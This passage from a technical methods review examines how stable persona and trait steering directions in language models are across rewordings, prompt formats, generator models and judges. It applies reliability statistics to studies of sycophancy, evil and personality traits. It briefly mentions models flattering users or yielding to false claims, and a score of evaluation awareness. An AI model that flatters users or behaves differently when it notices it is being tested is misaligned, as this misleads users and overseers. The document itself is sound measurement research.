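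Any error in the rerun cosine changes the corrected value. If the true rerun cosine were 0.85 instead of 0.90, the result would be 0.85, and if it were 0.95, the result would be 0.76. When the wording has no effect, chance can push the ratio above 1. To test whether wording has any effect, one can repeatedly reassign the 15 runs to the five wordings at random, recompute the gap between the two averages, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed gap. Whole runs must be shuffled rather than individual cosines, because every run appears in 14 pairs.

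Some wordings may also give noisier directions than others, for example because they leave more details for the generator model to fill in. Dividing the cosine between two wordings' directions by √(RₐR_b), where Rₐ and R_b are their rerun cosines, adjusts for this noise. Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation. It needs a rerun cosine for each wording, so the test reruns all five and not just the original.

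A component common to all traits counts as part of s, so it inflates this result as it did the split-half result. Suppose directions for unrelated traits have an average cosine of 0.40 in the same example. Subtracting the shared component leaves 0.32 of the squared length for the trait itself, and the noise-corrected cosine becomes 0.32/(0.32 + 0.18) = 0.64. The earlier figure of 0.80 is correct for the whole vector but overstates how stable the trait-specific part is under rewording.

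### Adding other generator models

All 15 runs in the example used the same generator model. If that model writes rather theatrical prompts regardless of the trait description, all 15 directions will include that theatricality, and the calculation will count it as part of the trait. We need to vary the wording and the generator model together to detect this.

Psychologists use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, when a test score depends on influences such as who marked the test and which questions it contained. They call each of these influences a facet, vary the facets in combination, and estimate how much of the variance comes from each. The method suits a trait direction reasonably well if we treat the direction's thousands of entries as a profile of scores.

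Suppose three generator models each receive three wordings, and each of the nine combinations produces two prompt sets, for 18 runs in all. Each prompt set belongs to the wording and model that produced it, so prompt sets can't be crossed with the other facets. Let D be the variance due to the wording, G the variance due to the generator model, and P the variance due to the prompt set, including everything random that follows from it. Let I be the interaction between wording and generator model, which is the extent to which a wording affects one model differently from another. The cosines below are invented and extend the earlier example.

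| What two runs have in common | Expected cosine, if all parts add up to 1 | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and generator model | S + D + G + I | 0.90 |
| Generator model only | S + G | 0.72 |
| Wording only | S + D | 0.60 |
| Neither | S | 0.50 |

By subtraction, the wording accounts for 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, the generator model for 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22, the interaction for 0.08 and the prompt set for 0.10. The shared part is 0.50. It appeared to be 0.72 with a single generator model because the calculation could not separate that model's effect from the trait's.

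These estimates can then show where extra data would help, a step known as a decision study. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which examines the brands that language models recommend, uses one to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both. For trait directions, suppose two research groups each average over n_d wordings, n_g generator models and n_r prompt sets per combination, with no wordings or models in common. The expected cosine between their averages is

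C = S / (S + D/n_d + G/n_g + I/(n_d n_g) + P/(n_d n_g n_r))

| Wordings | Generator models | Prompt sets per combination | Runs | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0.80 |

Ten prompt sets from the same wording and model barely improve the direction, because most of the variance comes from sources other than the prompt set. Nine runs spread over three wordings and three models do better than ten runs of any other kind in the table. The best choice depends on the variances, which is the reason to estimate them first.

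Noël did this calculation for a score that ranks four Qwen2.5 models by evaluation awareness. The reliability of the ranking was 0.018 with one pair of framings and one sample of test items. Unlimited items would have raised it to only 0.021, and unlimited framings to 0.541. The study concerns framings and scores rather than descriptions and directions, but it shows that a researcher can waste effort collecting more items when adding framings would help much more.

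The analysis has to account for the crossed design. In the invented example, the average cosine among the nine runs in the table's last row would be 0.58. These runs contain only three wordings and three generator models, so they are not independent. If we treated them as independent, the Spearman-Brown correction would put the reliability of their average at 0.93 instead of the correct 0.80. Noël reports the same mistake in real data, where 36 pairs of framings gave a reliability of 0.629 when he ignored the crossing and 0.257 when he accounted for it.

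Small designs also give imprecise estimates. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of a safety comparison from five models, four software setups and four benchmarks, and got 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. A study of trait directions with three generator models has the same weakness, even though each vector has thousands of entries. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) recommends running the same estimators on data where the measuring instrument has no effect. For directions, this could mean shuffling the wording labels within each generator model and repeating the calculation.

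Finally, a variance estimate applies to the kind of wordings the researcher sampled. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats its prompts as a sample from a broader universe of commonly used strategies, and a paraphrase test makes a similar assumption about descriptions. Five paraphrases written by one author in an afternoon probably vary less than descriptions written by five research groups. However, a wider sample is useful only if the descriptions still refer to the same trait. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise makes its calculations explicitly conditional on all prompt variants measuring the same construct.

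### When a rewording is a new definition

"Sycophantic" shows how easily a rewording can break that condition. Robertson and colleagues' definition covers praise, agreement, and changing one's views to match the user's. Someone who wanted to shorten it could reasonably keep only one of these:

- *Flattery:* "gives the user exaggerated praise."
- *Agreement with false claims:* "agrees with the user's claims even when it knows they are false."
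- *Yielding under pressure:* "abandons a correct answer when the user objects."

Each sounds like a fair gloss on "sycophantic", but they classify responses differently. Suppose a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5.

| The model's response | Flattery | Agreement with a false claim | Yielding under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the user's brilliant mind, then answers 6 | yes | no | no |
| Answers 5 straight away, without praise | no | yes | no |
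| Answers 6, then says it can't be sure when the user objects | no | no | yes |
| Answers 6, then switches to 5 when the user objects | no | yes | yes |

By contrast, "heaps excessive compliments on the user" is a paraphrase of the flattery definition, because it gives the same column.

Some of these behaviours are known to have different directions. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used arithmetic and simple factual questions, and independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response contained praise. They kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally, then computed difference-of-means directions on nine datasets and combined them for each behaviour. The directions for praise and for agreement with false claims had a cosine below 0.2 at every layer. A cosine of 0.2 between a flattery description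 and an agreement description in a paraphrase test would therefore not be a sign of instability, because the two stable directions would represent different behaviours.

Directions from a trait pipeline would probably be closer together, though. Vennemeyer and colleagues balanced praise against agreement, whereas a generator model asked to write a flatterer may well write one who also agrees with everything. They also started from labelled examples rather than trait descriptions, so their cosines don't measure how much a description's wording matters.

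A much smaller edit can also change what the definition covers. If we delete "even when it knows they are false" from the agreement definition, it also covers agreeing with a user who is right. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the directions for agreement with true claims and with false claims had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25. The deletion might therefore have no visible effect on a direction extracted from an early layer, but make one from a later layer look severely unstable. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a case of this confusion, in which a steering direction intended for sycophancy captured agreement in general.

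### Checking that two wordings mean the same

We can't use the cosine to decide whether two descriptions are equivalent, because the test is supposed to explain the cosine. If we called every pair with a low cosine a redefinition, no paraphrase could fail the test. Evidence of equivalence has to come from how people or judge models apply the descriptions.

To check whether two wordings mean the same thing, researchers can collect a fixed set of responses that they did not generate from any of the wordings under test. Each rater scores all the responses using one randomly chosen wording. If two wordings mean the same thing, raters who saw different wordings should agree about as well as raters who saw the same one. Agreement between raters who saw the same wording is the baseline, as reruns are in the main test.

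This baseline can be well below perfect agreement. In *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), two experienced schoolteachers judged whether responses contained excessive praise, with only a definition of praise to guide them. Their agreement was 0.581 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the researchers had reached 0.742 with each other, but the teachers and the researchers agreed at only 0.454 on average. With a baseline of 0.58, a kappa of 0.55 between raters with different wordings would be good evidence that the wordings are equivalent, and 0.30 would suggest that the meaning had changed. The lower agreement between teachers and researchers is also a reason to assign raters to wordings at random, so that differences between groups of people aren't mistaken for differences between definitions.

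The set should include plenty of cases that plausible readings of the description would classify differently, such as praise without agreement or agreement with a true claim. If 90 out of 100 responses are either openly grovelling or neutral, raters with very different definitions will still agree on most of them. A general measure of text similarity is a poor substitute because it can also miss differences between definitions. It may rate the agreement definition with and without its last clause as nearly identical.

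A judge model can do the same job at lower cost, provided that the same judge scores the responses for every wording. When Robertson and colleagues had three judges score identical responses, the average scores were 59, 48 and 40 out of 100, although the judges largely agreed on which steering settings produced more of the trait. Rewording the description might shift the scores in the same way. The researcher should therefore compare the ranking of the responses and the share that pass the cut-off, because a wording that adds ten points to every score leaves the ranking unchanged but lets more responses into the contrastive data.

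It is best to finish this check before computing any directions. A researcher who has already seen the cosines will be tempted to decide that the paraphrase whose direction differs most from the others changed the meaning, and dropping it would make the remaining directions look more stable than they are.

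## Changing the prompts that elicit the trait

Rewording a trait's description affects the direction because a generator model writes the prompts from that description. Researchers can also keep the trait fixed and change the prompts directly, for example by showing the model worked examples instead of giving it an instruction. Several groups have done this, and their directions for a single trait often have a cosine below 0.5 with each other.

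If two sets of prompts for the same trait give different directions, we need to know why before calling the direction unstable. More examples will reduce a difference caused by sampling error, but not one caused by the format of the prompts. If the two sets elicited different behaviours that we had labelled as the same trait, the directions should differ.

### Seven prompt types for the same questions

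The widest comparison is in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, where Braun varied the prompts around his two-choice questions. He combined up to three components: an instruction, five worked examples, and one of the two answers appended to the question. He used seven of the eight possible combinations, leaving out the one with no components because its two prompts would be identical.

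In the narcissism dataset, for example, one instruction tells the model to answer as someone with a strong sense of self-importance, and the other as someone who values humility. Braun read the activation at the answer when the prompt included one, and otherwise at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would respond.

| Prompt types compared | Cosine between their directions |
|---|---|
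| All seven | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| The four with a supplied answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Supplied answer plus an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| The three without a supplied answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |

The lowest value, 0.07, must come from comparing a type that supplies the answer with one that doesn't, since the values within each group are higher. Braun suggests this is because producing an answer and producing the token after it require different computations. But this can't explain the cosines of 0.32 to 0.44, because he read all three of those types at the same point in the prompt. Two of them contain the same instruction, and adding worked examples to it was enough to lower the cosine to 0.44 or less.

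Sampling error can't explain these values either. For the two prompt types with an instruction and no supplied answer, a direction computed from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data direction on most datasets. If the full data were again 500 pairs, the formula for overlapping samples gives a noise ratio of about 1.1 or less. Two fresh samples of Braun's usual 250 pairs would then have an expected cosine of 0.996, so correcting the 0.44 for noise leaves it at 0.44.

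The prompt type with only a supplied answer is much noisier. At the noise ratio of 24 estimated earlier, two fresh samples of ten pairs would have an expected cosine of only 0.29, about as low as the cosines between different prompt types. Braun warns that with 5 to 30 pairs, the variation within a type hides the differences between types, whereas with 200 or more, the cosines within a type exceed 0.99.

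The instruction prompts converge so quickly because each dataset has exactly one instruction for the trait and one against it. Only the questions change from pair to pair, and averaging keeps whatever all the pairs have in common. In an invented example, the trait contributes (3, 0, 0) to every direction, the particular instructions add (0, 4, 0), and the particular worked examples add (0, 0, 4). Any large sample of instruction prompts gives (3, 4, 0), so two samples have a cosine close to 1. The worked examples give (3, 0, 4), which is just as repeatable. The cosine between the two directions is 9/25 = 0.36, and adding more questions doesn't change it.

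The extra (0, 4, 0) could come from anything besides the trait that differs between the two instructions. In the narcissism dataset, one instruction also mentions leadership and success, and the other mentions altruism, so the direction may contain some of each. The layout of the prompt mostly cancels when we subtract one average from the other, because both prompts in a pair have the same layout.

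To test this, a researcher could write ten pairs of instructions for each dataset and compare the directions they produce. If these directions also have a cosine of about 0.4 with each other, the wording of an instruction is enough to explain the gap between instructions and worked examples. If they have a cosine of 0.9, instructions give a different direction from worked examples for reasons beyond wording.

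The higher cosines among types with a supplied answer may not be better evidence of stability. These directions all come from the same appended answers, read at the same token. If "Yes" matches the trait more often than "No" in a dataset, they will all include part of the difference between "Yes" and "No", which will raise their cosines. Pairing each answer equally often with each end of the trait would remove this component.

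*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the 2025 workshop paper that the thesis builds on, also reports that the seven prompt types often produce different directions, although no type clearly steered better than the others.

### Separating format from noise

*From Stories to Features* gives a way to test whether the difference between two directions is larger than the noise. In Qwen3-8B, the directions for warmth against coldness and for empathy against indifference have a cosine of 0.943. To check whether such similar directions are distinct, the paper splits each concept's stories into two halves, each with 500 stories per end, and computes a direction from each half. It corrects the cosine between these two directions for the full set of stories, then compares it with the cosine to the nearest other concept. This second cosine is also measured across halves,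 so that the two directions don't share noise.

The comparison measures distance as the sine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are perpendicular. For all 1,036 concepts in three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. We can apply the same ratio to Braun's prompt types. A cosine of 0.44 between types corresponds to a sine of 0.90, and a cosine of 0.99 within a type to a sine of 0.14, so the difference between types is more than six times the noise.

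Directions for two different concepts can have a cosine of 0.94 when the researcher elicits both in the same way, while directions for one trait elicited in two ways can have a cosine of 0.4. These figures come from different models and methods, so the comparison is only rough.

We can't tell from the ratio whether the format or the behaviour is responsible. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes a case in which format seems to dominate. It examines how language models represent concepts such as "antonym" in the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. The representations cluster by concept within multiple-choice prompts, but representations of the same concept are nearly perpendicular between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts.

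The proposed explanation is that a multiple-choice question makes the model evaluate the options, compare them and select a label, so the selected heads capture these steps along with the concept. Format should affect a trait direction less, because subtracting the opposite prompts removes any effect of format that both ends of the trait share. Format can still affect the direction if its effect differs between the two ends. For example, the worked examples of a rude character may all be short while those of a polite character are long.

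A further subtraction would detect a format effect that recurs across traits. For each trait, the researcher subtracts the direction extracted with one format from the direction extracted with the other. The difference is the change due to format, plus some noise. If the differences for unrelated traits have high cosines with each other, the format adds much the same component whatever the trait, and the researcher can estimate and remove it. If the cosines are near zero, the change is particular to each trait and probably comes from the wording of individual prompts or from different behaviour. Braun's 36 datasets and seven prompt types would suit this test well.

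### One trait played by several characters

Role-play is another way to vary the prompts. Geng and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct to answer as a fictional character, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". For each trait, they chose the five characters volunteers had rated highest and the five rated lowest. They paired the two groups by rank, the highest with the lowest and so on, and computed a direction from each pair.

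As the first section noted, directions from different character pairs had a median similarity of 0.595 for the same trait and 0.003 for different traits. The second median is near zero partly because the order of a scale's ends ("warm to cold" or "cold to warm") is arbitrary, so positive and negative similarities balance out.

For the 365 traits with all five directions, Geng and colleagues also compared each character pair's direction with the average of the other four. The median similarity was 0.747. The rise from 0.595 looks like extra evidence of stability, but averaging alone would produce most of it. If single directions have a cosine of R with each other, a single direction and the average of m others have an expected cosine of

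R√m / √(1 + (m − 1)R)

For R = 0.595 and m = 4, this is 0.71. The small remaining gap is unsurprising because the two medians come from slightly different sets of traits.

Under the general form of the Spearman-Brown correction, the expected cosine between the average of these five directions and the average of five new ones is 5R/(1 + 4R), or 0.88. The final directions are therefore a good deal more stable than the figure of 0.595 suggests. This estimate covers only a change of characters, because every character faced the same ten scenarios.

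Some of the variation between character pairs must be sampling error. Each character answered ten scenarios three times, giving at most 30 responses for each end of the trait, and fewer after the judge's filter. Running the same characters again would measure this error. If the directions from the two runs had a cosine of 0.75, the noise-corrected cosine between character pairs would be 0.595/0.75 = 0.79, and the remaining difference from 1 would be due to the characters.

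Part of that difference is likely to be leakage, because characters have other traits besides the one being extracted. A direction that contrasts Baelish with a plain-spoken character probably includes his courtly manner of talking as well as his cunning. The 385 final directions use 877 different characters to fill 3,850 places, so the average character appears about four times. A researcher could therefore test for leakage with the existing data by comparing pairs of traits that share a character with pairs that don't. People would have to consider the two sets of pairs equally related, and the shared character would have to be at the same end of both scales. If sharing a character raises the cosine, the directions contain something of the character beyond the trait.

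### Naming the trait, the character or both

Geng and colleagues also compared role prompts that named only the trait, only the character, or both. The framing strongly affected how many traits gave enough usable responses.

| Framing | Traits kept, of 402 | Harmful ends with too few responses, of 54 | Mantel correlation with human ratings, 220 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 255 | 18 | 0.635 |
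| Character only | 310 | 5 | 0.707 |
| Character and trait | 385 | 0 | 0.775 |

For the last column, they took the 220 traits that worked in all three framings, computed the similarity between every pair, and correlated the resulting matrix with one built from human ratings. This Mantel correlation shows whether traits that people consider similar also have similar directions in the model. By this measure, adding characters to the prompt improves the directions.

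However, the Mantel correlation doesn't measure how similar the directions from two framings are. If a change of framing rotated all 220 directions in the same way, the matrix would stay the same, even though each trait's new direction could be perpendicular to its old one. The similarity between the two matrices is also uncertain, because two matrices that correlate at 0.635 and 0.775 with a third can correlate with each other at anything from about 0.00 to 0.98. To compare the framings, a researcher would need to compute the cosine between each trait's directions.

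Sampling error could explain some of the gap between 0.635 for trait-only prompts and 0.775 for combined prompts, because the trait-only prompts left fewer usable responses, which makes the directions noisier and lowers the correlation. A separate check suggests that this effect is small. When Geng and colleagues kept only the ten most extreme responses for each end of 112 traits in the combined framing, the Mantel correlation fell from 0.864 to 0.832, a drop of less than a quarter of that gap. But ten ordinary responses would be noisier than the ten most extreme, so the proper control is to draw the same number of responses at random in every framing.

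A bigger concern is that prompting with characters may raise the score by mixing the characters' other traits into the directions. The human matrix treats two traits as similar if the same characters score high on both. Suppose cunning characters in fiction also tend to be cruel. A direction extracted from cunning characters will then contain some cruelty, and the human matrix will contain the same association. The directions will agree better with the human matrix, even though the cunning direction is a less pure measure of cunning.

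The human matrix covers 2,000 characters, including the 877 that appear in the prompts. Rebuilding it from the other 1,123 would show how much of the agreement depends on this overlap. It wouldn't control for a general association between cunning and cruelty in fiction. That would require characters who differ in cunning but are similarly cruel, and they may be hard to find. Until someone runs these controls, the trait-only figure of 0.635 is the safer estimate of how well the model's trait directions match human impressions.

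### Descriptions, conversations and stories

Base models, which have learned only to continue text, don't reliably follow a system prompt, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to elicit traits in other ways. They usually used a description, which introduces a man called Alex who intends to cause harm and then starts a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". For one trait, evil, they also tried dialogue and narration. The dialogue prompts contain sample conversations and stop just before Alex's next line. The narration prompts contain sample stories, followed by a neutral scenario for the model to continue.

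The cosines between the three directions were all below 0.5, both in OLMo-3-7B and in another open model, Apertus-8B. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that each strategy recovers a different direction. The choice of judge doesn't explain the difference. When they repeated the OLMo-3 extraction with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge instead of GPT-4.1-mini, directions from the same kind of prompt but different judges had cosines of 0.93 to 0.99, compared with 0.43 to 0.48 for different kinds of prompt.

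Sampling error might explain at least part of the difference between the directions from the three methods. The filter kept 72% of the pairs from descriptions, 28% from narration and 14% from dialogue. If each method started with 100 pairs, as the descriptions did, only 14 dialogue pairs remained. The earlier formula for two separate samples gives the cosines that sampling error alone would produce if all three methods had the same true direction.

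| Comparison | Reported cosine, one direction from each judge | Expected from noise alone, for k = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narration and dialogue | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Description and dialogue | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Description and narration | 0.48 | 0.63 |

A noise ratio of 25 is an assumption, but it is close to the 24 estimated for Braun's noisier datasets. With that much noise, the dialogue direction would have a low cosine with the others even if nothing about the trait had changed. Only the gap between descriptions and narration would clearly need another explanation. The high agreement between judges doesn't rule out this much noise, because if both judges filtered the same responses, the resulting directions share most of their sampling noise.

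The control is again to rerun each method, using the same number of pairs every time. If two runs of the dialogue method produce directions with a cosine of about 0.9, the low cosines between methods are not just sampling noise. If the cosine between the two runs is 0.4, the experiment needs more data.

There is also some evidence that the prompts elicited different kinds of evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the model with each direction and had GPT-4.1 sort the evil responses into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, retaliation by a threatened ego, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. In OLMo-3, the direction from descriptions gave more retaliation, while the one from dialogue gave more idealism and very little sadism. But in Apertus, the dialogue direction gave noticeably more sadism and retaliation. If dialogue tended to bring out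 one kind of evil, we would expect the two models to agree more. The differences may depend more on which few examples passed the filter.

Labelling the responses used for extraction would be a more direct test than labelling the steered output. The researcher could then select responses so that each method has the same mix of categories, and recompute the directions. If the cosines between them rose substantially, the original directions differed because they represented different behaviour. If the cosines stayed below 0.5 with enough data, the format would be the more likely cause.

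The drafting model also changed along with the format. GPT-5.1 helped draft the dialogues, while a Llama model with its refusals removed drafted the stories, because more capable models often refused to write them. People then edited both. Having one model draft all the material would separate the effect of the format from that of the drafting model.

### The same trait in the model and in the user

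A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Geometry of Self-Other Distinction in Language Models*, keeps the text fixed but changes whether it is presented as the model's or the user's. It computes an ordinary trait direction from the model's own responses. It then feeds those responses back to the model as user messages, with a standard system prompt, and computes a second direction from the resulting activations. According to the post, the two directions are often nearly perpendicular, even though each has high split-half reliability.

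This is weak evidence, because the post gives no figures for the cosines or the reliability, and LessWrong's moderators rejected it for insufficient quality. The reasoning is still worth following, because high reliability would rule out sampling error. Noise could make two estimates of the same direction look perpendicular only by making at least one of them unreliable.

The post attributes the difference to the model's separate representations of itself and the user, arguing that the content is identical. But it compares activations from different text, reading them at the end of the prompt, at the start of the response, or averaged over the response. When it averages over the response for evil, for example, the model-side activations come from the model's own malicious text, while the user-side activations come from the model's reply to a malicious message, and that reply may well be cautious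 or disapproving.

The same problem arises at the end of the prompt, where *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracts its versions of the two directions in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. On the model side, the model has by then read an instruction to show the trait but hasn't written anything, whereas on the user side it has read a message that already shows the trait.

Being malicious and responding to malice are different behaviours, so their directions could be perpendicular even if both were stable. To test whether the speaker's role matters by itself, a researcher could put the same malicious and harmless texts in the user's turn and in the model's turn, average the activations over the tokens of those texts, and compare the directions from the two turns. A high cosine between them would mean that the original difference came from what the model was doing when the researcher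 read its activations. A low cosine would be much better evidence that the model represents a trait differently in itself and in the user, provided that the split-half cosines were high for both directions.

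## Changing the model that writes the contrastive data

Switching to another generator model can change the contrastive data even if the trait description and the kind of prompt stay the same. As of October 2026, no published study appears to report the cosine similarity between trait directions extracted from different generators' data. The closest experiments either compare how well such directions steer a model or change the judge model instead of the generator.

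### What a generator model adds

When the description of a trait is short, its portrayal depends on the generator model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear and adjusting one's stated beliefs to suit the listener. In the example they print, the sycophantic character drops each opinion as soon as he senses disagreement. Another generator could equally have written a character who constantly compliments people. The choice matters because praise and agreement with false claims have quite different directions, as Vennemeyer and colleagues found. It also seems to affect the responses. Few of the responses used to extract this direction contained emotional validation, one of the three kinds of sycophancy the researchers looked for, and they think their prompts partly explain such patterns.

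Models also have stock examples of a trait. The printed prompt for evil describes a cold schemer who treats life as a game of chess, and its counterpart describes a thoughtful helper, so the two differ in coldness and calculation as well as malice. If a different generator model usually wrote villains as violent bullies, the resulting direction would probably include some anger.

Each model also has a recognisable style. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of several models had written each answer to a shared set of prompts. The classifier was highly accurate, and shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy, so much of a model's style must lie in its choice of words. If a generator writes both ends of a trait in the same style, the subtraction removes most of the style's effect. But the style may differ between the ends. The evil character's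 description is more literary than the helper's, and the target model may imitate that difference in its responses.

Some generator models refuse to write harmful material, as happened with the evil stories, and others may tone it down, which is harder to notice. Suppose a cautious generator writes a milder villain, and this halves the length of the true mean difference while the noise stays the same. The noise ratio k then quadruples, say from 6 to 24, and the split-half cosine with 100 pairs per half falls from 0.94 to 0.81. The direction looks less stable even though the target model represents the trait just as well.

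Generators also differ in the range of questions they write. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) reports that some models produce fairly uniform text and others vary more. Each question has answers from both ends of the trait, so its topic largely cancels out, but the way the trait shows in that setting doesn't. If every question about cunning is set in an office, the direction will represent office politics better than cunning in general.

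Geng and colleagues checked their scenarios more carefully than most researchers do. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten scenarios per trait, and GPT-4.1-mini tested whether each one separated the two ends of the trait, avoided naming them and left both responses open. Gemini rewrote the failures up to three times, but 12 of the 414 traits still had fewer than ten valid scenarios. The criteria didn't require a trait's ten scenarios to differ from one another.

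### Writing prompts, writing responses and judging

Researchers often assign the three jobs to different models.

| Work | Prompts or scenarios | Responses | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues, descriptions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OLMo-3-7B | GPT-4.1-mini |
| *PERSONA*, Llama experiment | Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4.1-mini |

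In all three cases the target model writes its own responses, so the generator affects the direction only through what it asks for.

If one model did every job, it would probably repeat any misreading of the trait when judging responses. For example, a model that interprets "sycophantic" as "flattering" would write prompts requesting flattery, then give flattering responses high scores. Using a separate judge only partly solves this, because in the standard pipeline the generator also writes the scoring prompt. An independent check on the generator's interpretation therefore requires a scoring prompt from another source.

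### Responses written by another model

Researchers can also run the target model on responses it didn't write. This helps when the target refuses to show a harmful trait, but the contrasted responses may then differ in authorship as well as in the trait.

To see when this happens, suppose a response adds t to the activation if it shows the trait and −t if it shows the opposite. Its author's style adds a further component g. The difference of means is then

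same author at both ends: (t + g) − (−t + g) = 2t

different authors: (t + g₁) − (−t + g₂) = 2t + (g₁ − g₂)

The second case occurs when a researcher takes the malicious responses from an uncensored model and the kind ones from the target model. If 2t has a length of 3 and the authorship difference is perpendicular to it with a length of 4, the resulting direction has a cosine of only 3/5 = 0.6 with the trait. The split-half cosine cannot detect this or any other difference that all the pairs share.

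Mixing authors at both ends helps only if the proportions match. If the first author wrote a share p₊ of the trait responses and p₋ of the opposite ones, the difference of means is

2t + (p₊ − p₋)(g₁ − g₂)

Filtering responses with a judge can upset the balance of authorship. Suppose two models each write half of the responses at both ends, but the judge rejects so many of the target's responses for being too mildly malicious that the uncensored model wrote 80% of the remaining malicious responses and still 50% of the kind ones. Then 30% of the authorship difference remains, and the extracted direction has a cosine of 0.93 with the trait. To avoid this, researchers can pair each malicious response with a kind one by the same model and keep or discard the two together.

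There is some evidence that authorship has its own direction. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) steered models while they generated text in languages with little training data. It used one vector for the language and another for quality, and it interprets the quality vector as pointing towards human-authored text. In early layers, the quality vector significantly improved downstream models' performance in 45% of cases, compared with 34% for the language vector. This is only suggestive, because quality could include fluency and accuracy as well as authorship.

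A change of author doesn't necessarily alter a concept's representation much. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) compared emotions in synthetic sentences with the same emotions in eight human-written datasets, which ranged from Reddit comments to eighteenth-century German plays. The mean cosine between an emotion's average activations on synthetic and human text ranged from 0.83 to 0.94, depending on the model and on whether the human text was in English. But these averages include whatever is common to all sentences, which can raise the cosines. A difference of means subtracts that common part, so the cosine between, for example, an anger-minus-joy direction from synthetic text and one from human text could be lower.

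Another solution is to take the activations before the model responds. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), a method that learns to steer honesty, does this by giving the model the same question after "You are honest" and after "You are dishonest". The two activations are about 95% the same, and the difference can't contain the style of a response because the model hasn't written one. The wording of the two openings matters more, since nothing else differs. For ready-made text, *Persona Non Grata* matches length, topic and syntax, which leaves fewer ways for the style to differ between the two ends of the trait.

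### Four generator models and one benchmark

The experiment in *PERSONA* changes only the model that writes the contrasting system prompts. Four models wrote prompts for the two ends of each Big Five personality trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The resulting vectors steered Llama-3-8B on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions per trait. A trait's score is the sum of the scores for its two ends. The table shows the average over the five traits, along with results for the other methods tested on Llama-3-8B.

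| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.61 |
| Trait vectors, prompts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
| NPTI, which changes selected neurons | 9.43 |
| P², which prompts with a model-written trait description | 9.43 |
| Trait vectors, prompts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
| Trait vectors, prompts by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Trait vectors, prompts by Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |
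| Simple Prompt, which uses a single adjective | 8.39 |
| ActAdd, an earlier steering method | 8.20 |
| PAS, which uses selected attention heads | 6.93 |

Replacing Claude with the largest of the three Qwen generators lowers the method's score by 0.32. The paper calls a smaller difference, the method's 0.17 lead over NPTI, significant, so by that standard the generator clearly affects the result. With any of the Qwen generators, the method scores lower than NPTI and P². The paper still concludes that the method is robust to the choice of generator, because even with the smallest Qwen model it scores higher than ActAdd and Simple Prompt.

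The loss is probably too large to come from the choice of test questions. If the variance of 0.74 that the paper reports for the Claude version is the variance between questions, the average over five traits has a standard error of about 0.04. However, each generator has only one score, and a second set of prompts from the same model might have scored differently. The smallest generator's average loss of 0.67 could also mean either a small loss on every trait or a loss of 3.35 on one trait and none on the other four.

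These scores don't measure how similar the directions are. Suppose two vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.7 with the direction that changes the model's answers. Both push the model equally far along that direction, so they could get the same score. But if the remaining parts of the two vectors are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the vectors is only 0.7² = 0.49. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that evil directions from descriptions and from stories raised the evil score by an average of 12.8 and 12.2 points out of 100, although the cosine between them was below 0.5.

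Two vectors can also have the same direction but get different scores. *PERSONA* multiplies the raw difference of means by a steering coefficient without first scaling it to a standard length. If Claude wrote more extreme prompts than the Qwen models did, the vectors from its data may be longer and push the model further in the same direction. The 0.67 gap is therefore not evidence that the directions differ. Testing that requires the cosines between the vectors, which would take very little time to compute if the vectors were saved.

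The experiment may also underestimate the effect of fully changing the generator, because the paper doesn't mention using a different model to write the questions or the scoring prompt.

### Changing the judge or its cut-off

Only two of the published tests of the judge show how it affects the directions. *PERSONA* is not one of them, because its judges scored the model's behaviour after the directions had been extracted. It had judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the same steered responses, and their average scores differed by at most 3.4 points out of 100.

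Geng and colleagues tested the extraction by selecting responses with six different rules and recomputing the directions for 112 traits. They then compared each resulting matrix of similarities between traits with the matrix from their main rule.

| Responses used for each end | Correlation with the main matrix | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
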